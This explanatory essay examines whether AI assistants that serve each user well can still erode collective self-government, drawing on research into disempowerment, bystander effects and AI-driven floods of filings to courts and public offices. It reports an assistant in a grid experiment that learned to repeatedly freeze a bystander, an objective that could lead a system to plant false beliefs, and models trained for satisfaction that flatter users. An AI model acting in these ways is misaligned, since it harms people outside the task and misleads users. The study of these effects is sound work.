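# Can AI Assistants That Respect Each User's Autonomy Still Weaken Collective Self-Government?

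## What it means to respect one user's autonomy and what a self-governing public needs

An AI assistant is a program, usually running on a large language model, that answers questions, gives advice, drafts text and increasingly carries out tasks for its user. A developer can test how an assistant treats that user, such as whether it answers accurately and leaves decisions to her. Collective self-government is a society's capacity to work out what it wants and to achieve those goals through institutions accountable to the public. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether assistants that treat every user well could together still weaken that capacity.

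Suppose a town office asks residents about a plan to clear a forest for building. It checks everyone's identity, so nobody can write in under fifty names. Each resident sends a letter written with an assistant's help, which gives her real opinion in better prose than she would have managed alone. No assistant has misled anyone. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) notes that officials use coherence, style, structure of argument and volume as rough signs of how much people know and care. Once every letter has those qualities, it argues, officials can misread the public even though each letter is admissible.

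Suppose, for illustration, that the town has 1,000 residents and 100 of them care intensely about the forest. Without assistants, 80% of those 100 write a long, well-argued letter, and so do 5% of the other 900. The office receives 80 such letters from the first group and 45 from the second, so 64% come from residents who care intensely. With assistants, all 1,000 residents send one, and the share drops to 10%. That is also the share of all residents who care intensely, so the office can no longer treat a well-argued letter as evidence of intense concern.

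How much this matters depends on how reliably a good letter used to show that its writer cared. Good letters also reflected schooling and free time, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that channels of participation have long favoured organised and well-resourced groups. Some of the residents now writing to the office could never have done so before. Still, the officials now know less about who cares, and no one could discover that loss by looking at a single resident's conversations with her assistant.

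### Measuring how an assistant treats its user

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of whether assistants undermine the people they serve. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves her in any of those directions.

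The forest example comes from Sharma and colleagues. An assistant might lead a user to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It might leave her beliefs about the site alone but press her, without her noticing, to rank economic need above a landscape she values. Or she might understand the facts and care about the forest but, short of time, ask the assistant to draft her comment and get one that fails to express her position. An assistant that respects autonomy does none of these things, and it leaves its user the choices she would want to make herself. Deferring to an assistant does not in itself violate autonomy. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may hand over a decision, or lose a skill such as navigating by the stars, without being disempowered in their sense.

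They applied this to about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three dimensions, and the researchers saw only summaries of clustered conversations. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person values, they mainly rated the potential for distortion. They counted a case as "actualized" only if the conversation contained some sign that distortion had occurred, such as a user regretting having sent a message the assistant had drafted.

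| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 | none detected |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The severe rates in that form come from Anthropic's own summary of the study, which puts mild cases at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Actualized action distortion can slightly exceed the severe rate because the researchers looked for it in moderate cases too. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. Society and culture, the category closest to politics, had the highest rate of actualized distortion, about 0.65%.

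These numbers are rough. The automated ratings fell within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The study covers one company's product, and some of the researchers work for that company. It also looks at each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who acted on bad advice and never came back to say so. Sharma and colleagues think the actualized figures are probably a lower bound. They also note that at a hundred million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

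In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline, for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell below the baseline where the transcript showed that a user's values or actions had actually been distorted, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. Anthropic adds that users mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts themselves, and that the assistant provided them. User satisfaction is therefore a poor safeguard even for the individual, and a company that trains on ratings alone may make the problem worse.

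Sharma and colleagues find no meaningful problem in the great majority of conversations, so we can reasonably imagine a world in which there is none in any of them. Even then, their measure would deliberately leave much open. It does not assess whether the world matches a person's values, so someone can perceive accurately, judge authentically and act accordingly, and still live in circumstances she does not want. They also leave to future work the ways users may disempower other users, and structural disempowerment, in which AI narrows the range of actions open to people.

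### What a self-governing public needs

The public side has a definition but, so far, no comparable measurement. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026), a position paper, defines "collective self-determination", another term for collective self-government, as a society's "capacity to articulate its own interests and realize them through accountable institutions". It has a social side, in which citizens form, contest and revise their beliefs and preferences, and a political side, in which institutions turn those preferences into binding decisions. Damage to either side, or to the connection between them, weakens collective self-determination.

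Borrowing from older political science, they treat an institution as a system that processes information in a loop:

- Input: citizens send demands, preferences and facts to the institution, by voting, commenting on proposals, suing, protesting, petitioning or simply dealing with officials.
- Processing: the institution weighs what it has received under its own rules, as when a legislature debates or a regulator analyses a proposal.
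- Feedback: the institution announces its decision in a form that people can understand and contest, and what they learn shapes what they send next time.

The loop works only if each stage affects the next. In the forest case, residents still write, officials still read and the office still publishes a decision, but the link between input and processing has weakened because the letters no longer carry the information that officials try to read from them. If the decision then puzzles the residents, feedback suffers too, because they cannot tell whether the office ignored them or misunderstood them. The link between input and processing can also break when more admissible letters arrive than anyone can read.

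According to the February paper, risks to collective self-determination persist even if developers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend and value, because the risks come from use at scale and not from the behaviour of any one system. That claim is sweeping, and the March draft is more convincing because it is more careful. There Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute some risks to cost and scale, and no improvement in the model removes these. They attribute others to alignment methods themselves. For example, training for user satisfaction can produce a model that flatters people, and training for safety can narrow the range of opinion a model will express. Better training could reduce this second group of risks, but developers would have to give up some other things they want.

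The March draft also changes the definition from articulating interests to forming "shared judgments about common problems" and acting on them. This matters for assistants because members of a society may each know their own minds perfectly and still lack a shared judgment, and private conversations with a machine are an unlikely place to form one.

### What a per-user guarantee leaves out

A per-user guarantee is a promise or test result about how an assistant treats the person it serves. It compares the same user with and without the assistant, holding everything else fixed, including other people's behaviour. The definition in Sharma and colleagues has this form, since it concerns whether a conversation moves the user away from accurate beliefs or authentic choices. Their data only approximate this comparison because they had no group of similar people without the assistant. An ordinary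 randomised trial also has this form, because the people with and without assistants live in the same town and write to the same office.

Two hypothetical neighbours, Ana and Ben, disagree about the forest. The table gives an invented score for how well the office takes account of Ana's view. Ben's scores mirror hers.

| | Ben has no assistant | Ben has an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has no assistant | 3 | 1 |
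| Ana has an assistant | 4 | 2 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana gains a point by using an assistant. She scores 4 instead of 3 if Ben doesn't use one, and 2 instead of 1 if he does. The same is true for Ben. Yet each scores 2 when both use assistants and 3 when neither does.

The gap has a simple structure. Write W(a, b) for Ana's score, where a is 1 if she has an assistant and 0 if she doesn't, and b records the same for Ben. Then

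W(1,1) − W(0,0) = [W(1,1) − W(0,1)] + [W(0,1) − W(0,0)].

The first bracket is what Ana gains from her own assistant once Ben has his, here +1. A per-user guarantee covers only this bracket. The second is the effect of Ben's assistant on Ana while she has none, here −2, which no test of Ana's assistant on Ana can measure. If the second bracket is positive, zero, or a loss smaller than the private gain, good treatment of each user does add up to a good result for all of them. The argument therefore proves only that the public result can be worse. Finding out whether it is worse in a given setting requires evidence about the size of the second bracket there.

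Economists call the effect in the second bracket an externality, which is an effect of one person's choice that falls on others instead of the chooser. Exhaust fumes are the usual example. In the forest case, each polished letter makes polish a slightly weaker sign of concern in everyone else's letters.

The lower right corner of the table is also an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. If Ana gives up her assistant while Ben keeps his, she falls from 2 to 1. Both would prefer the upper left corner, but neither can get there alone. Respecting their autonomy doesn't help, because each is already choosing freely and well.

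Composition means that a property of each part carries over to the whole. Some properties do this. If no assistant deceives its own user, then no user is deceived by her own assistant, however many users there are. Likewise, if each letter is sincere, all the letters are sincere. But even if each letter, sent alone, would help the office see how much its author cares, all the letters together may not help the office see who cares most, because what it can learn from one letter depends on the others. Even a perfect score for every user on beliefs, values and actions would not show whether the letters together help the office, since that score does not include what the office learns.

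### Where the question comes from

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gave the wider worry its present form. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because of what people do on purpose, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human labour and thought to run. It describes the second reason as easy to overlook.

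Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee. A consumer can buy one because many people, mostly acting out of self-interest, grow, ship and brew it, and she has money to spend mainly because her own work is useful to others. Workers have received around 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, they will no longer receive most of the income, and businesses will have less reason to produce what they want. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose labour it no longer taxes. Economic power can then bring political and cultural influence, which makes these changes harder to stop. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power, and Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it.

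The argument depends on how much states and economies serve people because they need them, rather than because of law, habit and the vote. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the importance of this need is hard to see because nobody has ever observed its absence. That plausibly explains why people overlook it, but it also means there is no clean historical test. They also grant that states and economies have done terrible things while depending entirely on human participation. The argument is plausible as an account of incentives but unproven as a forecast.

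Assistants pose a narrower problem because they don't replace people. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest an intermediate stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working without it. If the joint output drifts from what the humans in those teams value, important work will too. That still involves distortion of the individual, but the forest office example shows a problem that doesn't. Officials used to learn something from residents' letters because writing one took some thought. An assistant removes that effort without changing the resident, her opinion or her vote.

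*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and applies this definition to individuals, groups and humanity. One party can have control while another has lost it, and people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Collective disempowerment, the loss of a society's capacity to govern itself, can likewise occur even if no individual has lost control of their own choices.

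### How many users, how few suppliers

Other people's assistants would have almost no effect on Ana if only a few people had them, but a large number now do. OpenAI says that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relayed a Bloomberg report on 3 December 2026. The company's figure in February was 900 million.

An independent estimate of reach is lower but supports the same conclusion. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (June 2026), by Jeff Mollins and three co-authors, uses web traffic to estimate the share of people who visit the main chatbot sites in the countries of the Global Partnership on AI. The average rose from roughly 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% a year later, and in Singapore the share rose from 36% to 63% during 2025. The method misses assistants inside other software. In the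 United States, the Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, as reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

What people ask for has also changed. Practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%, and coding help has fallen to 4.6%, according to OpenAI data reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026).

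Very few companies supply the assistants people use. Mollins and his co-authors counted visitors to only three sites, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and took these to cover essentially everyone, because people who use another chatbot almost always use one of the three as well. Smaller suppliers may still be a second choice for some people. ChatGPT is also less dominant than it was. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that Google's Gemini was gaining at ChatGPT's expense. The market is similarly concentrated among businesses that build on these models. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of enterprise use through programming interfaces. With so few suppliers, Ana and Ben may well have picked the same assistant independently.

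## How helping one person can take options away from another

Ben's assistant can leave Ana worse off by taking something she could otherwise have had. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular times for a manager. The manager's calendar improves, but the rest of the team finds it harder to arrange its own work. This can happen even if the assistant has no goal of limiting the team and no information about the effect on it. The paper calls people in the team's position bystanders because they share a setting with the assistant but it does not work for them.

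Researchers who tested only how the assistant treats the manager would find nothing wrong. To detect the bystander's loss, they have to measure what she could have done, and they have to do so without knowing what she wanted, since the assistant usually doesn't know either.

### Counting options in bits

They use a measure called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005 to study organisms and robots. In this technical sense, a person's empowerment is how much information her actions carry about what happens next. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people prefer to own one, even when they have no bottle to open, because it gives them more options.

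Empowerment is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If every action leads to exactly one outcome, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can reach. Suppose a colleague of the manager can book any of four meeting slots and always gets the one she chooses. She has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. The manager's assistant then starts reserving slots.

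| Slots reserved for the manager | Slots left | Colleague's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1 | 0 bits |

In the last row she still gets a meeting, but she has 0 bits because nothing she does affects when it takes place. The figures also depend on which outcomes we list. If going without a meeting counts as an outcome, she has 2.32 bits in the first row and 1 bit in the last. It therefore only makes sense to compare figures that use the same list of outcomes.

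Klyubin's original measure assumes that the person acts in whatever way would make her influence largest. Yang and colleagues use a variant, effective empowerment, which depends on how she actually behaves:

E(s) = I(A; S | s).

Here s is the current situation, A is her sequence of actions over the next few steps, and S is the situation that results. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S. In this variant, a colleague who always books Tuesday morning has zero effective empowerment even when all four slots are open, because a fully predictable choice carries no information. We get the 2 bits in the table by assuming that she is equally likely to pick any slot. Yang and colleagues make a similar assumption in their experiments. From each position, they simulate everyone moving at random and measure how much a person's first move reveals about where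 she is three steps later.

### When a bystander loses overall

A single reserved room is a small matter, and an assistant may do a bystander some good on other days. Yang and colleagues therefore add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, giving later moments slightly less weight. Call this total J. Bystander disempowerment is the difference between her total with some reference assistant and her total with the assistant under study:

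D = J(reference) − J(assistant).

If D is positive, the assistant has disempowered her relative to the reference.

Their theorem gives a condition under which this happens. It concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least some amount δ, both compared with the reference. Let η be how much more often the assistant takes such actions than the reference does, added up over the episode. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. Then

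if ηδ > ε, D is positive.

For example, if the assistant takes six extra trade-off actions that each take at least half a bit from the bystander, and her other gains total no more than 2 bits, she loses at least 1 bit overall. The size of the user's gain helps explain why an assistant would choose such actions, but it isn't part of the condition, so a large benefit to the manager doesn't reduce the colleague's loss.

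The proof is little more than subtraction, but it relies heavily on ε. Each δ already includes later losses, so the sum can count a door that stays shut for ten steps ten times, and ε has to be large enough to correct for that. The theorem is more useful for finding where bystanders might lose options than for predicting those losses. The obvious place to look is a bottleneck. Yang and colleagues show that closing a passage the bystander needs is a trade-off action whenever closing it also helps the user. Meeting slots and the hours officials have for reading letters can also be bottlenecks. Where nothing is scarce, an assistant may have no trade-off actions to take, and treating the user well then takes no options away from bystanders in this way.

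### The grid experiments

To see how often assistants learn to take such actions, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated five-by-five grids, each with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander are simple programs that take the shortest path to their own goal squares, score a point on arrival and then get a new goal. The assistant learns by trial and error, and its reward depends only on the user.

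The experiment compared two objectives for the assistant. One rewards it for raising the user's empowerment, without any knowledge of her goal. The other, goal inference, rewards it for working out where she is heading and helping her get there. The experiment covered four different sets of assistant powers, with 100 random layouts for each. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

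| What the assistant can do | Raises user's empowerment | Pursues user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The gap between the objectives is small enough to be chance in the first two rows, but far too large in the last two. Both objectives had the same starting layouts, so the difference comes from what the assistant learned to do. When the goal-pursuing assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so repeatedly as she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treats her movements as noise. The other assistant estimates the user's options by assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it has already allowed for her and has less to gain from stopping her. The researchers haven't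 tested this explanation directly.

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Among assistants that raised the user's empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box rather than only those beside it. A more flexible assistant may have more ways to help without getting in anyone's way. An assistant with a body can also get in the way by taking up room. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

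These percentages are not estimates of how often real assistants harm bystanders. The layout generator puts boxes around the user at the start, so the assistant nearly always has obstacles to move, and a five-by-five grid leaves little space for three parties. There is only one assistant, and the bystander never learns to avoid it, complains about it or asks the user to restrain it, as a real colleague probably would. The rates also measure how often a loss occurs, not how large it is.

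The choice of baseline matters even more. The study compares the assistant with one that acts at random. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because the user had no use for that corner. A random assistant would sometimes free her by accident, so the study counts this case as disempowerment, even though she would have been just as stuck with no assistant. For Ana, the relevant comparison is between Ben having an assistant and Ben having none, which these experiments didn't test. The figures for that comparison could be lower, or they could be higher, since a random assistant sometimes blocks people too.

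Evidence about real language-model assistants is thin. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but came to involve other people. It found 118 cases of risk, mostly from mixing up speakers, leaking private information, coordinating groups badly and confusing who has authority over what. A bystander's loss of options isn't one of its categories, though some cases come close, such as scheduling agents that commit to a plan before confirming that everyone affected is free. Researchers had built or tested a response to the risk in only 27% of cases.

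People without an AI assistant do not always lose when others get one. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a rental market in which half the customers got assistants, and detected no extra cost to customers who never had one. However, they measured only what customers spent, not what options they had.

### If the bystander has an assistant too

The natural reply is that Ana should get her own assistant. Yang and colleagues do not test cases where both people have assistants, so what follows about such cases is inference.

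Suppose Ana and Ben each want one of the four slots, and neither has an assistant. Each asks for a slot at random, and if they ask for the same one, neither gets it. This happens a quarter of the time, so each has three-quarters of 2 bits, or 1.5 bits. If both have assistants, the result depends on how the assistants deal with each other.

| Arrangement | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No assistants | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
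| Assistants settle each clash by a coin toss, and the loser goes without | 1.75 bits | 1.75 bits |
| Assistants divide the slots in advance, two each | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Ben's assistant reserves three slots first | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

A second assistant can make both people better off, make both worse off, or act too late to help its user, as in the last row, where Ana's assistant is slower than Ben's.

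The nearest experiment has no people in it, but it supports the idea that relative strength matters. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic cord. Each could turn only its own hinge and acted to increase its own empowerment. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright, stay there and hold the other down through the cord. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. If people with assistants behave at all like this, equal access to a free assistant won't be enough. Ana and Ben may do well if both use the free one, but badly if Ben pays for a faster one.

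Some theory also suggests that helping one person can take options away from another in contests where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos defines a player's POWER as the best result she could expect given how everyone else plays, averaged over the goals she might have. He proves that if the players' rewards always add up to a fixed sum, their POWER adds up to at least that sum, and equals it only in equilibrium.

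A chess game between two beginners shows how helping one person can take options away from another. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a draw as a win for Black. A player's POWER is the score they could get by playing perfectly against their opponent's current play. Each beginner could beat the other this way, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. Once both play perfectly, only one can win, and the total falls to 1. Assistants that improved both players' chess would have this effect.

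Each player loses only the chance to exploit the other's errors, which few people would call a loss of self-government. Much of life also isn't a fixed-sum contest. In the table of slots, tossing a coin leaves both people better off than having no assistants.

### Whose options should an assistant count?

A developer could change the assistant's objective instead of equipping the bystander. Yang and colleagues tried the simplest version, an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 further layouts, in which each person had to fetch a key before entering a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also scored more points, and the user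 scored fewer. In the one layout they show in detail, both still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only some of the help there.

Users may have little reason to choose such an assistant on their own. If Ana's assistant gives weight to Ben's options and Ben's gives none to hers, Ana gives something up and gets nothing in return. The two neighbours faced the same problem, which suggests that the change would have to come from a shared rule or from the few companies that supply most assistants. Sometimes a rule is enough, without any change to the assistants. If the office calendar lets each person hold only one slot at a time, the manager's assistant can never leave the colleague with fewer than three slots to choose from, or 1.58 bits. This rule doesn't require anyone to estimate empowerment, whereas an assistant with the joint objective has to know what each bystander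 can do, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

A plain sum also permits very unequal results. Suppose the manager and the colleague have 1 bit each, and some action would give the manager 3 bits and leave the colleague with none. The sum rises from 2 to 3, so the joint objective favours the action. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a total that would rule it out:

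P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI).

Here I is one person's power in bits, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ sets how much protection the least powerful get. With ξ = 1, the action lowers P from 0 to about −0.17, so an assistant maximising P would refuse it. More generally, if an action takes one person's last bit, no gain to k other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for it when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. That limit is one other person if ξ is 1, three if it is 2, and 1,023 if it is 10.

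No calculation can settle the right value of ξ. Heitzig and Potham defend strong protection by appealing to minimal individual rights, but concede that it may seem extreme. At ξ = 10, one resident's last remaining choice between two parking spaces would outweigh any benefit to a thousand neighbours who have 1 bit each. At a very low value, the formula protects hardly anyone. The formula also gives the user no more weight than anyone else, so an assistant that followed it strictly would no longer be the user's own assistant in the ordinary sense.

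Heitzig and Potham also object to measuring power by information alone, because this ignores whether people can achieve their goals. In the table of slots, dividing the slots in advance gives each person only 1 bit, less than having no assistants, yet it is the only arrangement in which both people are certain of a meeting they have some choice about. Heitzig and Potham instead list the goals a person might have, square her chance of achieving each one if she tries, add the squares and take the logarithm. If the only goals are the four particular slots, having no assistants still scores higher, at 1.17 bits against 1 (ignoring any discount for delay). If getting a meeting at any time is added as a fifth goal, dividing the slots scores higher, at 1.58 bits against 1.49. Whether the assistants have helped therefore depends on which goals someone chooses to list.

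Protecting bystanders in this way could conflict with respecting the user. Heitzig and Potham note that a system maximising their measure might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would lead everyone into a bad equilibrium. An assistant that respects autonomy could not do that. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the deception. Their work is still theoretical and does not settle who should count when very large numbers of people are involved.

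All these objectives calculate the total from each person's separate options, which doesn't suit a public that has to decide things together. Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that normally drift towards a common heading. As the agents aligned, their average empowerment fell, because each had less control over its own direction. When each acted to increase its own empowerment, the flock never agreed on a heading and split into two streams moving in opposite directions. A town that votes to keep its forest likewise closes off some options for every resident, so a total of individual options could fall. Heitzig and Potham mention in a note that one could also measure what groups can achieve together, but they don't develop the idea. Such a measure would have to count the residents' ability to save the forest together, which none of them could do alone.

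## When everyone's assistant petitions the same public office

Officials have limited time to read letters, and everyone who writes to them shares it. Offices have seldom had to ration this time openly, because a planning comment, a benefits appeal or a court claim takes effort to write and most people never write one. An AI assistant removes much of that effort.

### Effort as a filter

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the effort of making a submission as an implicit filter, which keeps the number of submissions within what staff can read and decide on. This filter could fail even before AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County and other jurisdictions had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.

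A small model shows whom the filter lets through. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, consider a person with a legal problem who can hire a lawyer, file a claim herself or drop the matter. If we leave the lawyer aside, she files when

πv ≥ (1 − a)d.

Here v is what she gains if she wins, π is her chance of winning on her own, d is the time and trouble of drafting, and a is the share of that effort that AI removes.

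Suppose Ana and Ben each have a claim worth $5,000 and a 10% chance of winning, so filing is worth $500 on average. Drafting takes Ana $200 worth of effort, because she writes official letters at work, and takes Ben $800 worth. Without assistants, Ana files and Ben doesn't. Ana would file even if her chance were only 5%, so the effort of drafting can stop a stronger claim while letting a weaker one through. If assistants halve that effort, both file.

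*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists the burdens that assistants can ease: learning the rules, completing the paperwork and coping with the stress of dealing with officials. Demand often rises when these burdens fall. The paper cites a Boston app for requesting city services, which led to 33% more reports. Some public budgets rely on people not applying. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past.

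### Why each person files more

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the result a congestion game, in which people share a resource that works less well for each of them as the others use it more, like drivers on a busy road. Here the resource is the state's attention. Each person gets more of it by submitting more, but together their submissions slow the channel for everyone.

Suppose an office serves 800 citizens and has 880 hours of staff time. Sorting a filing takes 0.1 hour, and reading one takes an hour. If staff can't read every filing, they choose at random which ones to read.

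| Filings per citizen | Total filings | Hours spent sorting | Filings that staff read | Readings each citizen can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 80 | 800 | 1 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 400 | 480 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 800 | 80 | 0.1 |

Assume first that nobody can file more than five times. If everyone else files once, a citizen who files five times can expect almost five readings. If everyone else files five times, she can expect 0.6 readings by also filing five times, but only 0.12 by filing once. Filing five times is the best choice for her, and for everyone else, in both cases. Each citizen can then expect 0.6 readings, whereas each would have had one if everyone had filed once. This is an equilibrium because nobody can gain by filing less while the others still file five times.

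Without the limit of five, things get much worse. If a citizen files k times and everyone else files M times in total, the number of readings she can expect is

k(880/(M + k) − 0.1),

as long as there is too much to read and some time left after sorting. She gains by adding filings until the damage to her own other filings outweighs the benefit. When all 800 citizens reason this way, they stop at about 11 filings each. Sorting then takes 879 of the 880 hours, and staff read roughly one filing in total.

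A person who only wants someone to read her complaint once has no reason to send it again while staff are reading everything. But if something else pushes the office past its capacity and staff read only 12% of filings, sending five copies raises her chance of having at least one read from 12% to about 47%. Spare capacity therefore protects an office by absorbing extra filings and removing the motive for sending them.

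An office can also run out of time even if no one files twice. If 4,000 different citizens file once each, staff again read only 480 filings. If the original 800 citizens file once each but their letters take two hours to read, staff read only 400. Most of the evidence so far concerns longer letters and new filers.

### What has happened to public services so far

Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents substantially strain a public service by causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests to it. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now search the web and use other tools.

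To find cases, they had a language model search for services that might be affected, across 13 areas of government in 12 countries. It named 2,288 candidates. A service entered the dataset only if it met three criteria:

- There was a plausible and specific way for AI to make filing cheaper.
- There was evidence that demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
- A government source, or a reputable outside source such as an established newspaper, had attributed the change to AI.

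The result was 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. In 87% of cases, the assistant provided cheap, legally sophisticated text, which people then submitted themselves. Most seem to have acted in good faith, and only a few cases involved organised campaigns.

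Schmitz and colleagues warn that the dataset cannot show that AI caused the surges, or how common flooding is. Only 25 cases include figures on volume over time, and in some of them volume began rising before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The selection also favours AI use that officials can spot, such as a long letter in a chatbot's style, over short forms completed by an assistant, which look like any other form.

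Governments may attribute requests to AI on little evidence, as happened in Australia. In September 2025 the Australian government introduced a bill to change its freedom of information law, which lets people request government documents. According to the Parliament of Australia's digest, the bill included fees for some requests, a ban on anonymous ones and a power to refuse requests that would take more than 40 hours to process. The government cited AI-generated requests as one reason for the bill. But officials admitted to a Senate committee that they could not identify such requests or say whether they had received any, as Johnson (2025) reported in *No bots about it*. The government withdrew the bill in March 2026 after opposition from other parties and transparency groups, according to InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026).

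The evidence from Germany's social courts is stronger. These courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, and claimants pay no court fees. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of the courts attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI, and that some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Statewide figures are less dramatic. In Hesse, new cases rose by almost 20% in 2025, to 20,330, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were 46% higher than a year earlier, according to *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, 2026), the annual report of the state's higher social court. In North Rhine-Westphalia, ordinary claims rose by 9% in 2025, to 66,308, according to *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (Justiz NRW, 2026). Both states had more in 2018, with 27,879 new cases in Hesse and 89,384 claims in North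 Rhine-Westphalia, so the number of cases in 2025 can't by itself explain the strain.

The Hessian report attributes much of the strain to the content of the filings. Judges have to read long AI-written briefs in full and work through arguments that often rest on false facts or faulty references. When a court asks a claimant a question, the answer is often incomplete and comes in another long brief with new errors. Emergency applications, which need a quick provisional ruling, also rose from 15% of cases in 2025 to 23% in early 2026. Still, the average time the courts took to deal with emergency applications fell from 1.5 months in 2024 to 1.2 months in 2025, while ordinary claims took slightly longer. The report also names causes other than AI, such as high living costs and welfare reforms.

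### Self-represented cases in US federal courts

The most detailed figures come from the United States, where Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was roughly 11% for about two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, almost entirely because more people without lawyers were bringing cases. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing the complaint, and was almost absent in areas such as patents and securities fraud.

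Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the extra cases, because everyone gained access to it at the same time, so there is no comparison group.

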